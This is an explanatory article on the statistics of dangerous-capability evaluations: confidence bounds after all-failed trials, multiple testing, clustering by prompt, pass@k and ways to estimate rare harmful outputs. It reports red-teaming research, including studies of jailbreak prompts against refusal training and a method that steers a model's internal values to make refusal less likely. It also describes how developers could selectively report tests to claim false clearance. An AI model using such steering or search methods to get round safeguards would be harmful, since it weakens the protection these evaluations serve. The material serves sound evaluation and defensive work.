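A stopping rule based on precision may end testing before absence has been shown. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a score is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. The target in those evaluations was an interval less than 5 percentage points wide, but an interval from 0% to 4% would not exclude a success rate of 1%. For scores below 1%, the program therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the real width must be under 1 point. None of the nine evaluations scored low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately. The program can also stop when further attempts are barely narrowing the interval.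 Anyone using it to show absence should still check that the final upper bound is below the threshold rate.

### Testing several capabilities

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities at once. If a model has ten capabilities exactly at their threshold rates, and independent tests each have a 5% chance of false clearance, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

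The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the ten capabilities then has an error rate of 0.5%, and the number of consecutive failures needed for each rises from 299 to 528. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would now cause a false alarm 41% of the time instead of 26%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also discuss Simes's correction, which can be less strict but depends on assumptions about how the tests are related. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which is about experiments in companies, concedes that other methods find more real effects but still prefers Bonferroni, partly because it gives a valid confidence interval for every quantity measured and combines easily with sequential tests. A developer testing for capabilities can therefore publish ten upper bounds that are all correct together at least 95% of the time.

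Whether a developer needs the correction depends on how it will use the results. If it removes a safeguard for each capability test the model passes, every false clearance matters and the correction is necessary. If it releases the model only when the model passes all ten tests, the uncorrected tests are enough, because a model with even one capability at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test. The problem in that case is false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 0.1% for every capability would pass all ten 299-trial tests only about 5% of the time. This is a good reason to use larger tests that allow a few successes.

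### Selective reporting

The same arithmetic applies when a developer repeats a test and reports only the best result. If the developer runs 299 trials with each of five prompts, and the true success rate is 1% with each, the chance that at least one set contains no successes is 22%. If the developer publishes only that set, readers will see a correct calculation of 95% confidence and have no way of knowing about the other four. Developers can do the same by trying several scoring rules and reporting one, or by finding reasons to exclude trials in which the model succeeded.

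Researchers in other fields guard against this with *preregistration*, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a test of absence, the plan would state the threshold rate, the number of trials or the stopping rule, the number of successes allowed, the prompts and tools, the scoring, and the acceptable reasons for discarding a trial. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks whether an evaluation's developers published a timestamped plan before building it.

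*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can easily try many versions and keep the one that works. The paper also argues that preregistration need not discourage the exploration that turns up unexpected behavior, since researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploration. That label should not excuse a developer from reporting a dangerous success. A reproducible success found outside the plan is still evidence that the model has the capability, even if the planned trials all failed.

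Developers who release models every few months could register a test before the next model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a study that did this. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, with rules for which future models would count. They ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and used five later models to check whether the result lasted. Registering in advance stops researchers from adjusting the protocol to suit the model under test, but it doesn't make a small test any stronger. Ten failures in ten preregistered attempts still leave an upper bound of 26% on the model's success rate.

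## How do prompts, sampling settings and repeated questions change the bound?

Suppose testers write 20 prompts that ask a model to exploit software flaws and run each prompt 50 times, and the model fails every time. If the 1,000 runs are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. But runs of the same prompt tend to end the same way, because the cause of the first failure, such as a confusing instruction or an especially hard flaw, is still there in the other 49. If each prompt always gave the same result, the testers would learn no more from 1,000 runs than from 20, and the bound would be 14%.

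### What more runs can average out

Results vary for several reasons, and repeating the same prompts helps with only one of them.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | The model happens to start with a different idea | More runs |
| Wording | One phrasing confuses the model | More wordings |
| Task | Some flaws are harder to exploit than others | More tasks |
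| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, tools | Testing other settings |

Chance differences between runs can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of six AI agents on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences grew into different strategies. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), another programming test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt and 18 when given three attempts at each. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have recorded failures on seven tasks that the model could do.

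In other tests, the results depend mostly on the task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 of 512 in the other. This close agreement is weak evidence of how the agent would do on 128 different tasks, because differences between tasks account for about two-thirds of the variance in its results. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, found the opposite pattern, with both successes and failures among the eight runs in 63% of the results for individual tasks, across four models and two test setups.

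### The design effect

Suppose testers run k prompts m times each. Let B be the variance in success rates between prompts, and W the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score as:

variance = B/k + W/(k × m)

Running each prompt more often shrinks only the second term, so testers with a fixed budget of runs estimate the average most precisely by using as many prompts as possible. In an example from the paper, B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten prompts 40 times each.

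The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is B/(B + W), the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if all prompts have the same success rate, and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. The formula above can then be rewritten as:

variance = (B + W)/(k × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance the average would have if all the runs were independent. The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance becomes because the runs come in clusters. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. With 20 prompts and 50 runs of each, the results are:

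| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper 95% bound after 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 0.77 | 38.7 | 26 | 11% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 14% |

The values 0.3 and 0.77 are realistic. Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, usually by asking each question 64 times. They found that ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, 6.6% of which it answered correctly. Of these cases, that is probably the closest to a test that a model nearly always fails.

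Different questions can also form clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which widen the error bars when a model's scores on questions in the same cluster tend to be all above or all below its average. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the design effect was about 9, and the test was as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

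When every run fails, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one. Bootstrapping whole clusters, as software such as *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) does, doesn't help either. Testers also can't estimate ρ from the failures, so they have to take it from somewhere else, such as easier tasks or a more capable model, and should choose a value near the high end of what they find.

Clustering is most severe when a human expert revises each prompt after reading the model's last answer. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts as one trial, because each depends on those before it. To get a second trial, testers must start again with a different expert or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

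### Why the design effect is only a shortcut

The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the upper bound after a run of failures depends on the probability of seeing no successes. A *beta-binomial model* calculates this probability directly. It assumes that each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each failure on a prompt then makes it more likely that the prompt has a low success rate, which lowers the chance that its next run will succeed.

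Let p be the average success rate across prompts, and let ρ be 0.1. The chance of success on the first run of a prompt is p. After one failure it falls to 9p/10, after two to 9p/11, and after 49 to 9p/58. These 50 chances add up to about 17.4p, so 50 runs of a prompt are equivalent to about 17 independent trials. The 20 prompts together are equivalent to about 350 independent trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.9%, half the shortcut's result.

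The beta distribution is also an assumption. Suppose instead that about one prompt in seven works 11% of the time and the others never work. The value of ρ is still 0.1, but the bound is now 1.6%. No other pattern with the same ρ gives a higher bound, so the shortcut's 1.8% is slightly higher than necessary here. It is impossible to tell from a thousand failures which pattern is right. Kaur recommends publishing two bounds, an exact one that treats the runs as independent and another from a method that models the clustering. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

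*Hierarchical models* extend the same idea to several levels, such as runs of a prompt, prompts for a task and tasks within a field. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for fitting them, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. To demonstrate it, the researchers tested four AI models on GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. On most tasks, the AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A binomial model with no separate success rate for each task did not fit these results well, and a beta-binomial model fitted better.

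Hierarchical models estimate the success rate on one task partly from results on the others. For example, if the agent failed all eight attempts at one of the 128 coding tasks, its success rate on that task, judged alone, could be as high as 31%. But on most of the tasks the agent either always succeeded or always failed, so a hierarchical model would probably estimate a much lower rate. This is reasonable if the tasks are alike. If the AI model failed every dangerous task and succeeded only on easy, harmless ones, the estimate depends heavily on assuming that success rates vary in the same way in both groups. It also depends on the prior, which Luettgau and colleagues defend partly by arguing that analysts must state it openly, so others can criticize it.

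The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports a similar approach. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate how difficult each question is and how able each AI model is. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, describes two sets of questions on which the AI models averaged about 83%, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent when they answered the same table question repeatedly, and their performance varied more from one table question to another. ρ was therefore higher for the table questions, a difference that the average scores don't show.

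### Rates per prompt and per response

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how hard a result is to interpret when responses are clustered by prompt. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and judged its output more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. It reports only that safeguards failed in about half the responses to one of the four prompts.

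If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four flagged prompts could contain 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. If it flagged prompts based on an average across responses, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and the rate could be higher.

A rate per prompt also depends on how many responses the testers sample. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time to every prompt, and testers flag any prompt that produces one. They will flag about 1% of prompts if they sample one response per prompt, 5% if they sample five, and 39% if they sample 50. Two companies could therefore publish very different figures for equally safe models. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for a claim about deployment, since responses are what users receive. The rate per prompt may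 be more useful for assessing the risk from someone who can repeat a prompt until it works, provided the company says how many responses it sampled.

### How sensitive results are to wording and settings

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only the formatting could move one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models with many paraphrases of each instruction and found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures should not be applied to them.

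Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently within a family, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

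This matters for claims of absence because the five best models succeeded at least once in every family. A tester who saw one of them miscount the mugs and concluded that it could not count objects would have been wrong. The exam probably exaggerates how often such mistakes happen, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. It also does not isolate the effect of wording, since some variations change the picture or the objects. Its questions are easy for these models, and wording could have a larger or smaller effect on a dangerous task, which may be near the limit of what a model can do.

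*Temperature* is the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At zero, it always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs agree. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, any chance below 50% becomes 0% and any chance above 50% becomes 100%. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions.

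Sampling at temperature zero can completely hide a capability, because a model that would be right 40% of the time at the normal temperature can be wrong every time at zero. Repeated runs of the same prompt will also be nearly identical. If a model fails all 50 runs of each of 20 prompts, the 1,000 failures should therefore count as 20, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on its success rate.

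Reasoning effort, which determines how long a model works before it answers, also matters. Luettgau and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on GAIA at several levels of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *HiBayES*, reports that more effort improved performance for some models. No number of failures at low effort can bound the success rate at high effort. Testers also cannot treat settings as a random sample, because users choose them. It is sensible to test the settings that a determined user would choose and to report which ones were tested.

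### The average prompt or the best prompt

Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Many disputes about error bars come from confusing the two. The 1,000 failures in the example support several different claims, each with its own bound:

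| Claim about the success rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Average over the 20 prompts tested | 0.3% |
| Average over all similar prompts, if ρ is 0.1 | 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the method |
| Average over all similar prompts, whatever ρ is | 14% |
| Best of the 20 prompts tested | 5.8% |
| Best prompt anyone could write | none |

The first bound holds for any value of ρ because it covers only the prompts tested. The bound on the success rate of the best of the 20 prompts is the usual one for 50 failures, because each prompt had 50 runs. The testers do not need to correct for having 20 prompts, since the result requires every prompt to fail on all its runs. To show that none of the 20 has a success rate of 1% or more, they would need 299 failed runs of each prompt, or 5,980 runs in all.

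Whether the average over prompts or the best prompt matters depends on who chooses the prompt. If a hospital wants to know how often a model will give its staff wrong doses, the average over the questions staff ask is the right measure, because nobody is trying to make the model fail. Attackers choose their prompts and will keep the one that works. A low average can hide one prompt that works well, just as it can hide one task that the model does well. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability must therefore cover the best prompt an attacker could find. Mizrahi and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of paraphrases, recommending the best prompt's score for developers building a particular product, who can also choose their prompts.

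The two goals require different tests. Running 1,000 different prompts once each is the best way to measure the average success rate, and 1,000 failures would give a bound of 0.3% on it. But one of those prompts could have a 95% success rate and have failed its only run by chance. If a single prompt fails 1,000 times, the bound for that prompt is 0.3%, but the test provides almost no information about other prompts. A reasonable compromise is to try many prompts a few times each, see which ones bring the model closest to success, and then run those several hundred times.

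The testers should base their conclusion on the new runs of the prompts they selected. If all 20 prompts have a true success rate of 1% and the testers run each one 50 times, there is an 85% chance that at least one prompt will succeed twice or more, an observed rate of at least 4%. Reporting that figure as the best prompt's success rate would exaggerate the danger.

No number of runs gives a bound for the best prompt anyone could write, because attackers do not draw prompts at random from the testers' collection. The relevant comparison is with the best prompt that a particular kind of attacker could write without already knowing the answer, since almost any model could "succeed" by copying a finished exploit from its prompt. Testers can try to match that attacker's skill and time, and also have to consider fine-tuning and better tools. The confidence bound does not include their judgment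 of how close their search came to finding that attacker's best prompt.

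## How rare must success be, and how can a rate too small to observe be estimated?

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will look incapable to anyone who tests it a few dozen times. But someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000). To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate p must satisfy:

1 − (1 − p)^1,000 < 0.05, which gives p < 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000), or about 0.005%

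Testers would need about 58,400 straight failures to show a rate that low. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tries.

| Tries by users | Rate that gives a 5% chance of any success | Straight failures needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 585 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 58,400 |
| 1 million | 0.000005% | 58 million |

In every row, testers need about 58 times as many trials as users will make. If they run only as many trials as users will, and all of them fail, the users' chance of at least one success could still be as high as 95%. A regulator willing to accept a 50% chance could require only about 4.3 trials for each expected try. All these figures assume that users' tries are independent and have the same success rate as the test, so they understate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each failure.

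### When extra tries help

Extra tries are useful only to someone who can tell which one worked. A hacker can run 1,000 candidate exploits against a copy of the target software and keep any that work. Someone with 1,000 candidate recipes for a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to test each one. If each recipe has a 0.1% chance of being right and this person can test only ten, the chance of success is 1%, compared with 63% for testing all 1,000. A threshold rate of 0.5% would then be strict enough.

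A rough check can restore most of the advantage. Suppose an expert, or another AI model, can reject 99% of the bad recipes without rejecting any good ones. Out of 1,000 recipes, about ten bad ones and one good one will remain on average, and testing those 11 in the laboratory is almost as good as testing them all. The threshold rate for a biological task therefore depends on how well users can filter answers, and their filtering may improve after the model's release.

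Tries also cost money. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, recommends reporting the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A leading model solved one of Irregular's cryptography challenges in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224 on average. On a longer challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in about 4% of runs, at $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, because many criminals could afford these sums.

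The same approach works when no run has succeeded. By the rule of three, the expected cost per success could be as low as a third of what the testers spent, or about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs. If testers and attackers pay the same price per run, testers would have to spend about $584,000, with no successes, to show that an attacker with $10,000 has less than a 5% chance of success.

Irregular also describes attacks in which cost matters less. A state agency trying to enter a well-guarded system may get only a few tries, since a failed one can alert the defenders or close the way in. With so few tries, a 1% success rate may pose little danger.

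### The chance of at least one success in k tries

*Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a task with success rate p. Testers do not know p, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that using the observed rate in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. This happens because pass@k rises steeply at first and then levels off as p increases, so a test with unluckily few successes lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky test raises it.

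The paper's alternative is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over repeated tests. Testers run n trials, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 200 trials. The chance that a random 100 of the 200 include neither success is (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or 25%, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75%. The shortcut gives 63%. The difference is small when successes are common. With 50 successes in 200 trials, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both methods give a pass@10 of about 94% or 95%.

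An unbiased estimate can be far below the upper confidence bound. If all 200 trials fail, the formula gives zero for every k up to 200, but the upper 95% bound on the success rate is 1.5%, and at that rate pass@100 is 78%. The formula also cannot estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of samples taken. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), StarCoder's developers took 200 samples per problem from open coding models but only 20 from models they reached through a company's interface, which is too few to estimate pass@100.

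### Why an average rate misleads

On a single task, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But when researchers gave models many tries at a whole set of tasks, the *coverage*, or average pass@k over all the tasks, approached 100% much more slowly. It followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries reduced the gap between coverage and 100% by roughly the same factor.

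*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how success rates vary between tasks. The model soon solves the easy tasks, and the remaining failures come from tasks with very low success rates. The table compares two sets of tasks that both have an average success rate of 1%.

| Tries per task | Unsolved if every task has a rate of 1% | Unsolved if rates are spread evenly from 0% to 2% |
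|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.5% |

In the last column, the unsolved share eventually falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in tries. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1. If tasks pile up near zero, b is below 1 and coverage improves even more slowly.

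In tests on 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models give harmful answers, each problem or prompt followed the exponential curve, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The average for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, because every prompt worked on that model within the allowed number of tries, leaving no hard cases to slow the average down.

A tester who calculated coverage from the average success rate of 1% would expect the model to solve practically every task within 1,000 tries, but one in 20 might remain unsolved. An average can also hide a task that the model does well, so a threshold rate should apply to each dangerous task separately.

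Forecasting coverage at very large numbers of attempts is difficult because the forecast depends on tasks that the model never solved in the test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) finds statistical flaws in the standard ways of fitting the coverage curve, which hurt most when data are scarce. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the tasks' success rates. They treat a task with no successes in n attempts as having a rate between zero and 1/n, and choose the distribution that puts the same share of tasks in that range as had no successes in the test. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the error about tenfold. The method still assumes that the unsolved tasks follow the same distribution as the others, but the test results would look the same if the model could never solve some of them.

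Many tasks turn out to have small but nonzero success rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The experiment measured willingness more than ability, but the same statistics apply.

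An AI grader judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo shows that the grader was more accurate than this on Olmo's answers, but it may have been less accurate on other models' answers.

### Breaking a task into milestones

Since testers can rarely run 58,400 trials of a long task, researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates too small to count. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method*. Testers divide a task into stages that the model must complete in order. They start the model at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier ones already done, and measure how often it completes that stage. They then multiply these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

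Suppose a task has two stages, each with a 5% success rate. The whole task then has a success rate of 0.25%, and 100 complete runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes. If testers instead ran each stage 100 times, they would expect about five successes in each. Multiplying the two observed rates would give an estimate for the whole task with about a tenth of the variance of the estimate from complete runs.

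In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 completed often enough to measure the real success rate. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a full run as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When they counted any correct final answer, as a real user would, the measured rate was above the interval for seven tasks and inside it for the other three.

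| Task | Measured success rate | Upper limit from milestones | Estimate from expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Calculate a marathon runner's time to the Moon | 25% | 23% | 0.0% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 97% | 0.4% |

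The measured rates are estimates, so a small gap such as 25% against 23% could be due to chance. The larger gaps are very unlikely to be. Even on the first task, which had only three successes, a true rate of 0.3% would produce three or more successes in 100 runs less than 1% of the time.

The milestone method gives low estimates because it counts only the testers' route to the right answer, and a model can take others. It may do the stages in a different order, just as a programmer fixing a large piece of software can often start with any of several bugs. Højmark and colleagues got low estimates even though they had chosen tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, which should have favored the method. They expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex.

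Because of this downward bias, the milestone method cannot provide upper bounds. A developer who reports a success rate below 0.3% when the true rate is 3% has made a false clearance, however careful the trials were. More trials make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong number. A method that overestimates would cause false alarms, but a regulator could still rely on it to clear models. The milestone method can still show that a model is dangerous. If it puts the model above the threshold rate, and it errs only by leaving out other routes, the true rate is even higher.

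### What a record of failed milestones covers

When a model fails every run at every milestone, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what that record shows about how often the model would succeed in a long series of attempts. In one example, a task has four milestones, and the model has failed ten times at each. If the four have equal success rates, the 40 failures put the upper bound on that rate at 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the model would pass all four milestones in a row about 6 times in 100,000.

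The risk from repeated attempts, each meaning one try at one milestone, depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the model back to the start, the 40 recorded failures are enough to conclude that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, but if the model keeps its progress, they are enough for only ten. A hacker who is thrown out of a network after each mistake resembles the first case, and one who keeps control of every computer already captured resembles the second. A test report that doesn't state what happens after a failure could therefore make the 40 failures seem to cover far more attempts than they do.

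Unlike the milestone estimate, the calculation gives a valid upper bound if its assumptions hold. It assumes that there is no other route to the goal, which was false in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. It also assumes that a model starting from a state the testers prepared is at least as likely to pass the next milestone as a model that reached that point by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this second assumption.

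### Counting an expert's help

For milestones that the model never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions. Testers rank these by how likely the model was to write them, and a human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress. A pick further down the list gives the model more help, so it lowers the estimated success rate more. Picking action number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i × (i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

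The factor is never above 1/2, even when every action on the list would have worked. In a task with 30 easy steps, an expert who always picked the first action would get an estimate of about one in a billion for a model that never fails. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the success rate on all ten of their tasks. The model completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. The estimates also had little relation to the measured rates.

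Rescaling the results would not help. Testers could add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task until its estimate matched a hard task's. The real success rates would still be far apart, so no formula could recover both from the same estimate.

### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

A prompt that fails in a test may have been close to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use this information to predict what will happen when people send a model many more prompts. Their method has four steps:

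1. For each of several hundred prompts, measure the probability that the model responds with the behavior in question. For one exact response, testers can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise they have to sample many responses.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
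4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 works one time in a thousand. The number of zeros has halved, from six to three. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about 3% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 18% of the time.

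Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how well the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250.

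The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is a large improvement, but a valid 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time, and the method has no margin of error to make up the difference. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same source as the testers', which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model. Testers need at least ten prompts with a measurable chance of success. For some substances, fewer than ten prompts qualified after 100 responses each, so the researchers had to collect 500 per prompt. The method can't be used if every response to every prompt is a failure, because there is nothing to fit the line to.

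### Making successes common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is an older method for estimating rare events. Testers change the conditions so that successes become common, then give each success less weight to correct for the change. Suppose a model normally gives a certain answer once in a million samples, and an altered version gives it 10% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the altered version, about 100 will contain the answer. If each of those is 100,000 times less likely under the normal model, it counts as 1/100,000 of a success. The total is 0.001 successes in 1,000 samples, or one in a million, which matches the normal model's rate.

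Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, altered the inputs instead of the model. They estimated how often very small language models would produce a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) when given random text. The true rates, measured from about 4 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect the token even once by ordinary sampling.

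On the largest model, the better of the two versions of importance sampling had an average error score equal to that from underestimating every rate about fourfold or overestimating every rate about elevenfold. Using one well-chosen constant as the estimate for every token scored as badly as a fivefold underestimate or a 36-fold overestimate. Adjustments based on the true rates, which testers would not know in practice, improved both scores.

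Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, but it can easily underestimate the rate. If a rare output can arise in two equally likely ways and the altered inputs produce only one of them, the estimate will usually be half the true rate. If they produce neither, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that need no successful example. These methods fit a distribution to the internal values from which the model computes its output, then calculate how often values from that distribution would produce the rare output. In their experiments, these methods were less accurate than importance sampling.

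Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply a different technique, *multilevel splitting*, to the same kind of small model. They draw possible internal states and score each by how close it comes to producing the token. They discard the low scorers, replace them with slightly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeat with a higher cutoff. They then estimate the token's probability by multiplying the shares of states that pass each cutoff. The procedure resembles the milestone method but uses a numerical score instead of a fixed route. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the model's real internal states.

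The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored errors. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their new method was better on two models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates heavily, one of Wu and Hilton's methods could score best because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that such a method may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks. This supports the case against the milestone method, but a tendency to overestimate in a few experiments does not guarantee an upper bound.

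Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers from somewhat larger models. They add a signal to the model's internal numbers that makes it less likely to refuse, then correct the estimate for this change. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to confirm much lower rates. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

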